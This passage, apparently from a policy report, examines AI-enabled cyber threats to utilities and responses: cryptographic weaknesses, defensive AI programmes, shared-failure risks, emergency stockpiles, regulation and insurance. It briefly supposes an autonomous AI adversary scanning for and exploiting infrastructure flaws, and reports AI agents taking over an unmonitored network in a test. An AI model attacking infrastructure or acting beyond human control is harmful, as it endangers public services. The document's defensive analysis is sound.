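The emergency is good evidence that people can coordinate a repair under pressure, though conditions were fairly favorable. Researchers on the defenders' side reported the flaw and kept it secret for ten weeks, but an AI adversary that found such a flaw first would give no notice. Most website owners can also install an update in minutes, while updating equipment at a pumping station may require a site visit.

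### Weaknesses in cryptography

Most flaws are mistakes in a program, so correcting the program removes them. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. Its developers have since fixed the flaw.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Correcting the software cannot fix these weaknesses, so users have to switch to different cryptography. The companies recommend post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, because the new US standards rest on different mathematics. They have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. They did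 not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, had already told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The agency kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems, which Whitehouse stressed was not optional. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, and devices that update automatically will get it that way.

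That is reassuring for people with a bank account and a recent phone, but less so for grid operators. Whitehouse placed the threat in "the domain of national security", and grid operators worry most about attacks by hostile states. The companies also warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research. Since two laboratories found weaknesses separately, a third could probably do the same.

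Many controllers don't update automatically, and some lack the memory or processing power for a new cryptographic method. The greatest danger would be a weakness in digital signatures, which devices use to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. An attacker who could forge a signature could make harmful software look genuine, and the manufacturer would have to rely on the same weak check to deliver a replacement. Nobody has said publicly whether signatures are affected. The discovery changes little for many older controllers, because they accept commands without any cryptographic check.

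A utility can protect old equipment by putting a separate encryption device in front of it, as the Australian Signals Directorate already advises for rented links. If its encryption method fails, the utility then has to replace only that device. It may have to replace it more than once, since Anthropic has published research on a theoretical quantum attack on the replacement standards. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) argues that organisations should prepare for cryptography to change faster than they are used to. For a utility, that means buying equipment whose cryptography it can replace without scrapping the rest.

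### Who gains more from AI?

Defenders have some advantages. They have the code and the drawings, and can test their own systems openly, while an intruder has to work in secret. They can also get new models first, as Glasswing's partners did. In British tests, open-weight models lagged the leading models by seven months. That gives a browser company plenty of time to fix its software, but the power station in the example may wait longer than that for its next shutdown.

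More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of them sell the tools they recommend, but their estimate is close to the lead defenders had in the British tests.

Attackers need only one opening. If a utility has 40 devices that outsiders can reach, and each has a 2% chance of lacking an important fix, there is a 55% chance that at least one is open. Cutting the chance for each device to 0.5% reduces that overall chance to 18%. An attacking AI can check all 40 quickly and concentrate on old equipment that the manufacturer no longer repairs. It may not need to find a new flaw. Officials have complained for years that companies apply fixes and watch their networks unevenly, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling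 four major incidents a week* (2026).

Even after finding an opening, an intruder still has to reach the machinery, and a defender who notices any one step may be able to stop the rest. In the Zero Energy test, AI agents took over a well-built network that nobody was monitoring, so a small utility might gain more from good monitoring than from slightly faster fixes.

*AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a RUSI guest commentary, predicts that the danger will be greatest before defenders adapt. When automated hacking tools spread in the 2000s, both attackers and defenders used them, and the tools became routine. The commentary predicts that the contest will shift to work AI does less well, including attacking physical equipment and using insiders. This seems likely for ordinary software, but the dangerous period could last much longer for infrastructure,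 because operators keep their controllers for decades.

### AI programmes for infrastructure

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a programme to help defend the technology that runs power grids, water systems and transport. It offers models, engineers and threat research to eleven partners that utilities already use, including Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. The programme will begin with a small group to learn what works, and Anthropic has not yet published any results. The company conceded that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Constantin reports that it's unclear who will pay for the computing or how the partners will test fixes without interrupting services.

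Anthropic also started a free service that regularly searches open-source code and sends its findings to the maintainers without a person checking them first. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that the long-term goal is to automate most of the sorting and fixing. Unchecked reports arrive sooner but may be wrong, so they could add work for a team as busy as PHP's.

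The British plan, Cyber Shield, which the NCSC set out on 7 July 2026, is more ambitious and further from completion. "Red" AI agents would look for weaknesses in government and infrastructure networks, while "blue" agents would defend those networks in real time. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the organisations that own the networks would keep control of the agents. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of weaknesses does not.

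The July plan has no timetable. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that in May the head of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, spoke of having a national system in operation within five years. One of the plan's six requirements, as Futurescot lists them, is AI that owners can trust to make safe changes in real time. This may be the hardest requirement for a power station to meet, because a change that is safe on an office computer might stop a turbine.

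### When many utilities rely on one defender

A defensive AI that can block an intruder in seconds can also lock out a utility's own engineers. If many utilities use the same system, it becomes a shared point of failure, as CrowdStrike's security software did in 2024.

Suppose 500 utilities each use a defensive agent that wrongly disconnects its plant once every ten years on average. If the mistakes are unrelated, about one plant a week loses its connections, and its neighbours can help. If all the agents run the same model and a faulty update causes them to fail together, all 500 plants lose their connections at the same time, even if the average number of mistakes is unchanged.

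An attacker might deliberately cause defensive AI agents to disconnect hundreds of sites. It could do this by imitating an intrusion at each site, or by breaking into the agents' supplier, which may hold the drawings and code of every customer. An attacker could also benefit from stealing an agent that has permission to change a plant's settings.

The RUSI commentary warns about defenders' dependence on the few companies that make the best AI models. A change in the companies' prices, their safety rules or a government's export controls could cut a utility off from those models. Safety rules are a particular problem because a defender testing a network can look just like an attacker. Anthropic runs a scheme that lifts some restrictions for security professionals, but a small waterworks may have nobody who qualifies.

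A small waterworks with no security staff will probably be safer with an imperfect AI agent than with none. The most important decision is what the agent may do without asking. It could block a login or close an office connection on its own, since staff can reverse those actions in minutes. It could recommend stopping a pump but leave the decision to an operator. Where machinery needs protection faster than a person can act, a pressure switch or a damped valve is easier to test than an AI.

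Suppliers can also send updates to a few customers first, and neighbouring utilities can choose different products. Both measures would make a single mistake less likely to reach every utility, though using different products would give up some of the savings from sharing one system.

If the defensive AI runs in a distant data centre, a plant that cuts its outside connections during an attack loses access to it. The RUSI commentary proposes a British platform that can switch between suppliers' models and others that run locally. A smaller model on the plant's own computers might be less capable, but it could keep monitoring the network after the plant disconnected.

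## How can governments and households prepare, and who pays?

Households can store enough food, water and cash for several days, and governments can keep months of grain, fuel and medicine. Infrastructure companies tend to spend too little on protection because an outage costs their customers far more than it costs them. Laws, public money and insurance can each close part of that spending gap. Small water utilities in the United States still depend mostly on free help, which has reached very few of them.

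### Supplies for the first days

| | Sweden | Finland | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the supplies | Households | Government, companies and households | Households |
| How long they should last | At least a week | Months for national stocks, 72 hours at home | At least 72 hours |
| What they include | Food, water, warmth, radio, cash | Grain, fuel and medicines, plus home supplies | Food, water, medicine, radio, cash |
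| Main weakness | Relies on people acting | Someone still has to process and deliver the goods | Relies on governments and people acting |

In November 2024 Sweden began sending every household a new edition of its brochure *In Case of Crisis or War*. It asks people to manage on their own for a week if they can, so that the authorities can help those who can't. At the recommended three litres of drinking water per adult per day, four adults would need 84 litres for the week, which is a lot to store in a small flat.

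Finland also asks households to prepare for 72 hours, but unlike most countries, it kept large national stocks after the Cold War. Its National Emergency Supply Agency aims for roughly nine months of grain and five months of imported fuel. Drug companies and hospitals must hold three to ten months' supply of certain medicines. A small levy on electricity and fuel pays for much of the system, so people who use more energy contribute more.

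The European Commission set its 72-hour aim in March 2025, partly inspired by German and Nordic plans. The Irish Times (2025) reported that it is a recommendation to national governments, so households have no legal duty to follow it. On 3 November 2026 the Commission added guidelines on emergency bags, lessons for young children and help for disabled people. The first annual EU Preparedness Day will be in October 2027, according to Madata.GR's *Οδηγίες επιβίωσης 72 ωρών για τους πολίτες της Ευρώπης εξέδωσε η Κομισιόν* (2026).

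There is little good evidence that people follow this advice. Euronews' *Europe wants households ready for crises. What if you can't prepare?* (2026) mentions a University of Latvia survey in which only 8% felt prepared. This is a poor measure, since how ready people feel may not match the supplies they have. The European Commission's *Europeans believe they need more information to prepare for emergencies* (2024) reports a 2024 survey across the EU that helps to explain the reluctance. Almost four in ten people said they lacked the time or money to prepare, and almost two thirds wanted more information. More leaflets might help the second group, but they wouldn't help anyone afford a week's food.

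Three days is also short compared with the outages in this scenario. According to the German blackout study, shop shelves would empty after two to five days, so a household with 72 hours of food might run out at about the same time as the shops. The supplies still give the authorities time to organise. Suppose a region of one million people loses its shops and water. If 8% of them can manage alone, relief workers have to supply 920,000 people on the first day, compared with 400,000 if 60% can.

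### Cash, radio, medicine and places to get help

Card payments and cash machines are among the first things to fail in a blackout. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised people to keep €70 per adult and €30 per child at home. That should cover three days of essentials, provided shops can open their tills and give change. Sweden's central bank has worked with banks and shops on card payments that go through while the network is down. These would spare people from storing cash, but someone has to bear the loss if a customer's account is empty.

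A battery radio works without the telephone network or the internet, although people cannot use it to call an ambulance. With one transmitter and a generator, a broadcaster can tell hundreds of thousands of people which water is safe or where to find a doctor. The EU's list of supplies includes a radio that can receive shortwave (Birchard, 2025, *EU crisis preparedness*). Shortwave signals can travel thousands of kilometres, so listeners might still hear a foreign station if every domestic transmitter were off the air.

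Local points of help fill some of that gap. Many Swiss communities have chosen emergency meeting points, often schools or town halls, where people can report an emergency if the telephones fail. Ukraine opened thousands of "points of invincibility" from November 2022, after Russian missiles damaged its grid. They offer heat, water, phone charging and usually an internet connection. This is good evidence that a country can set up such places quickly in wartime, though Ukraine had working supply routes and foreign aid. People who can't leave home need someone to visit them. In the 2024 EU survey, people said they would rely on family and friends more than on the emergency services, so a list of neighbours who need help may be as useful as another generator.

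Medicine is harder to store at home than food. Doctors and insurers often limit how much a patient can collect at once, and some drugs need a refrigerator. Unopened insulin is normally refrigerated, though it lasts about four weeks at room temperature. A government could let patients with long-term illnesses keep an extra month's supply, using the oldest packs first. That would cost little for cheap tablets, but it could worsen existing drug shortages. Extra medicine also can't replace dialysis, so for patients who need it, the clinic's generator and fuel matter more.

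### Feeding people after a long loss of industry

If the whole world lost its industry for more than a year, home supplies and most national stocks would run out. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that yields of four main crops would then fall by 35% to 48%. People could make up part of the loss by eating crops that now feed animals. Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people directly eat about 55 of every 100 calories in the world's crops, and animals eat 36. The remaining 9 mostly become biofuel and other industrial products. People get back about 4 of the animals' 36 calories as meat, milk and eggs, for a total of about 59.

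| Fall in the harvest | Calories left, if people eat all the crops | Compared with what people get now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 169% |
| 35% | 65 | 110% |
| 48% | 52 | 88% |

Even in the worse case, people would have nearly nine tenths of today's supply, on average. This assumes that every crop falls by the same proportion as those four, that farmers stop feeding crops to animals, and that none of the extra food spoils on the way.

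*Feeding Everyone if Industry Is Disabled*, a 2016 paper by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, proposed ways to raise the harvest. Farmers could rotate their crops with beans, which add nitrogen to the soil, and use wood ash as a fertiliser. They could also clear more land and favour crops with the most calories. The paper concluded that feeding everyone was technically possible. That depends on normal sunlight, enough hand tools and seed, continued cooperation between regions, and a way to tell billions of people what to do, such as shortwave radio.

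The assumptions about cooperation and transport are doubtful, because food has to reach the cities and a government that feared famine might ban exports. The first year could be the most dangerous, even though the harvest would fall less than in later years, because nobody would yet have reorganised farming. A grain stock like Finland's would help most in those months, if people could mill the grain without the usual electricity. Much of the useful preparation is cheap, including testing the methods on a few farms and printing the instructions.

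### Why operators spend too little

A water company whose service fails for a day loses some income and pays for repairs. Its customers may lose much more, because restaurants close, factories stop and a hospital has to move patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outage costs the operator $1 million and its customers $20 million, and that spending $300,000 a year on better protection would cut the yearly chance of an outage from 10% to 5%.

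- The operator's average saving is 5% of $1 million, or $50,000 a year.
- The saving for everyone together is 5% of $21 million, or $1,050,000 a year.

The protection is worth three and a half times its price to society, but the operator would lose $250,000 a year by buying it. Each remedy changes the operator's side of this calculation:

| Remedy | Operator's yearly gain from buying | Operator's yearly cost | Does buying pay? |
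|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Penalty of $300,000 a year for going without | $350,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Public grant of $260,000 a year | $50,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Insurance for the operator's own losses | About $50,000 off the premium | $300,000 | No |
| Liability for customers' losses | $1,050,000 | $300,000 | Yes |

Households can't switch to another water utility if theirs is unreliable, as customers could in an ordinary market. They could agree to pay higher bills for better protection, but they rarely know how well protected their utility is, and regulators often try to keep bills low. Town-owned utilities also find it hard to raise charges, because voters notice the increase every month.

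Operators bear some of the harm from attacks. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026), attacks in recent years forced dozens of American water utilities to take systems offline, operate manually, or suspend billing or customer accounts. Being unable to send bills gives a utility more reason to improve its office security than to install a second controller at a pumping station.

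### What the law requires

| Law | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive on network security (NIS 2) | Manage cyber risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of a serious incident | In force since January 2023. Governments had until October 2024 to pass national laws, but 19 had not fully done so by May 2025 |
| EU directive on critical entities | Prepare for any hazard, from floods to sabotage | In force since January 2023. Governments had until July 2026 to choose the organisations it covers |
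| British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Extend existing rules to data centres and large IT contractors | Entered Parliament in November 2025 and was still a bill in early 2026, while the 2018 rules stayed in force |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | Became law in 2022, but the duty waits for a final rule, which CISA postponed from October 2025 to May 2026 |

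Of the two EU directives, NIS 2 covers computers and networks, and the other covers physical threats and shortages of staff or supplies. An organisation that a government designates as critical has to follow both. For the most important organisations, NIS 2 allows fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is enough to change the calculation above for a large company. But NIS 2 exempts most small companies, and it has no effect on a company until that company's country turns it into law.

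The British bill would allow fines of up to £17 million or 4% of turnover. It would also cover some contractors that serve many organisations, because they are often a shared point of failure. Existing British rules apply only to large electricity generators, so they did not cover the small plant attacked in July 2026.

The American act concerns reporting and does not require anyone to install better protection, but prompt reports would let officials warn the next target. Coker (2026), in *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas*, reports that the FBI had heard from 27 water providers by 30 July 2026, far fewer than the 100 or more that CISA eventually counted. Some of the difference is probably due to timing and to how each agency counted. But if several utilities did not report, their neighbours had less warning than they could have had. The draft rule would exempt water systems that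 serve 3,300 people or fewer.

### The American water rule that failed

In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two industry groups, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, joined the challenge. They argued that the EPA had stretched an old law to cover cybersecurity without following the proper procedure, and that small systems couldn't afford to comply. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

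So the courts never made a final ruling on whether the EPA has this power. Congress could settle this with a new law. Local leaders urged Congress to strengthen protection after the 2026 attacks, but any fix faces hurdles there, according to *Cyberattacks on US water systems raise alarms* (St. George, 2026).

A 2018 law still requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including cyber risks, and write an emergency plan, but they only have to certify to the EPA that they have done so. In May 2024 the agency said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the law. Some inspectors had found default passwords still in use.

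### Free help for water utilities

After the 2026 attacks, two programmes began offering small utilities help that they couldn't otherwise afford. The White House launched one of them, a six-month pilot called Project Watershed 250, in Texas on 31 August. Participating utilities receive assessments, hands-on repairs and newer defensive tools, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026). Sabin reports in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (2026) that thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, are providing services, and that lessons from the pilot will inform a possible expansion to other states.

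Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, so a six-month pilot can reach only a fraction of them unless much of the work is remote. It is also unclear who will pay when the pilot ends. A utility that has come to rely on free monitoring may then have to start paying for it or lose it.

The Water Watch Center opened on 7 August. It is a joint project of DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers, and the National Rural Water Association, which had helped defeat the EPA's rule. According to Water Online's *Hunting Viruses In Your Water System*, it began with five security companies that watch for intruders and respond to them. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that the centre pays the companies and utilities get the service free.

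The centre serves utilities with fewer than 10,000 customers, which account for about 45,500 of the roughly 50,000 community water systems (91%). *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 systems had contacted the centre by late November, or about 0.2% of those eligible after fifteen weeks. At that pace, it would take more than a century for all of them to make contact. New programmes often grow faster once they have results to show, but this one would have to grow enormously, and many of the most exposed utilities may not know they need it.

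Voluntary help tends to reach the utilities that already take security seriously. A legal duty reaches the others, but gives them no money or staff. A state could combine the two by requiring a few basic precautions, such as removing controllers from the open internet, and paying a shared team to carry them out. Twenty small utilities might then split the cost of one engineer.

### What insurance would pay for

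Insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks basic precautions, so in effect they act as private inspectors. They also pay for specialists after an attack. But ordinary cyber insurance covers mainly the company's own losses and legal liabilities. Because a utility usually owes its customers little for an interruption, its premiums don't reflect most of the harm from an outage.

Insurers are also likely to pay least in a full-scale conflict. After NotPetya, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for its losses, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's market has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to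 function. Many policies also exclude failures of the public power supply or telephone network.

An attack by an AI that no government controls might fall outside the insurance exclusion for attacks by states. The insurer and its customer would then have to argue about who was behind the attack, possibly for years, while the customer needed money for repairs.

Insurers have a sound commercial reason for these exclusions. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If one shared flaw hits all the clients together once a century, the average is the same, but the insurer must pay $1 billion at once. Governments can borrow on that scale, and the United States already shares insurers' losses from terrorism. A similar scheme for cyberattacks would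 need to require basic precautions, or operators would have even less reason to pay for them.

### Objections to spending more

Small utilities reasonably complain about cost. Monitoring that costs $20,000 a year adds $1 to each household's annual bill at a utility serving 20,000 households, but $100 at one serving 200. A rule that doesn't account for this difference could force a village to delay replacing a corroded pipe, which may be the greater danger to its water. Grants and shared engineers are a better solution than an exemption, since intruders attacked small systems in 2026 partly because those systems were easy to reach.

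A utility can also comply with a rule without becoming safer. Under the 2018 law, for example, the EPA learns little from a signed form about the passwords on the pumps. Regulators would learn more by watching a utility carry out an isolation test. Such tests cost more than a form and can go wrong, so inspectors could start with a single pumping station.

Preparation for one disaster may be useless in another. A family with 84 litres of water can't carry it if a flood forces them to leave, and frozen food spoils in a blackout. General supplies are less likely to have this problem. In spring 2020 Finland used protective masks from its emergency stocks against COVID-19, although some of the equipment was old.

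| Measure | Storm | War | Accident, such as a faulty software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water at home | Helps people who can stay there | Helps people who can stay there | Helps if shops or water pumps stop |
| Cash and battery radios | Help | Help while shops and transmitters work | Help |
| Stocks of grain, fuel and medicine | Help if roads are open | Help unless the enemy destroys the depots | Help in a long outage |
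| Local points of help | Help | Help, with shelter nearby | Help |
| Trained staff and manual controls | Help if the equipment is intact | Help if the equipment is intact | Help |
| Monitoring for intruders | Little use | Helps against hacking | Sometimes reveals the fault |
| Cyber insurance | Little use | Often excluded | Pays if the policy covers faults |

A government that doubts the danger from AI still has good reasons to pay for the measures in the first five rows, because they also help with storms and accidents, which happen every year. Monitoring is harder to justify on those grounds, but it can help keep intruders out of a pumping station, which stored food can't do.
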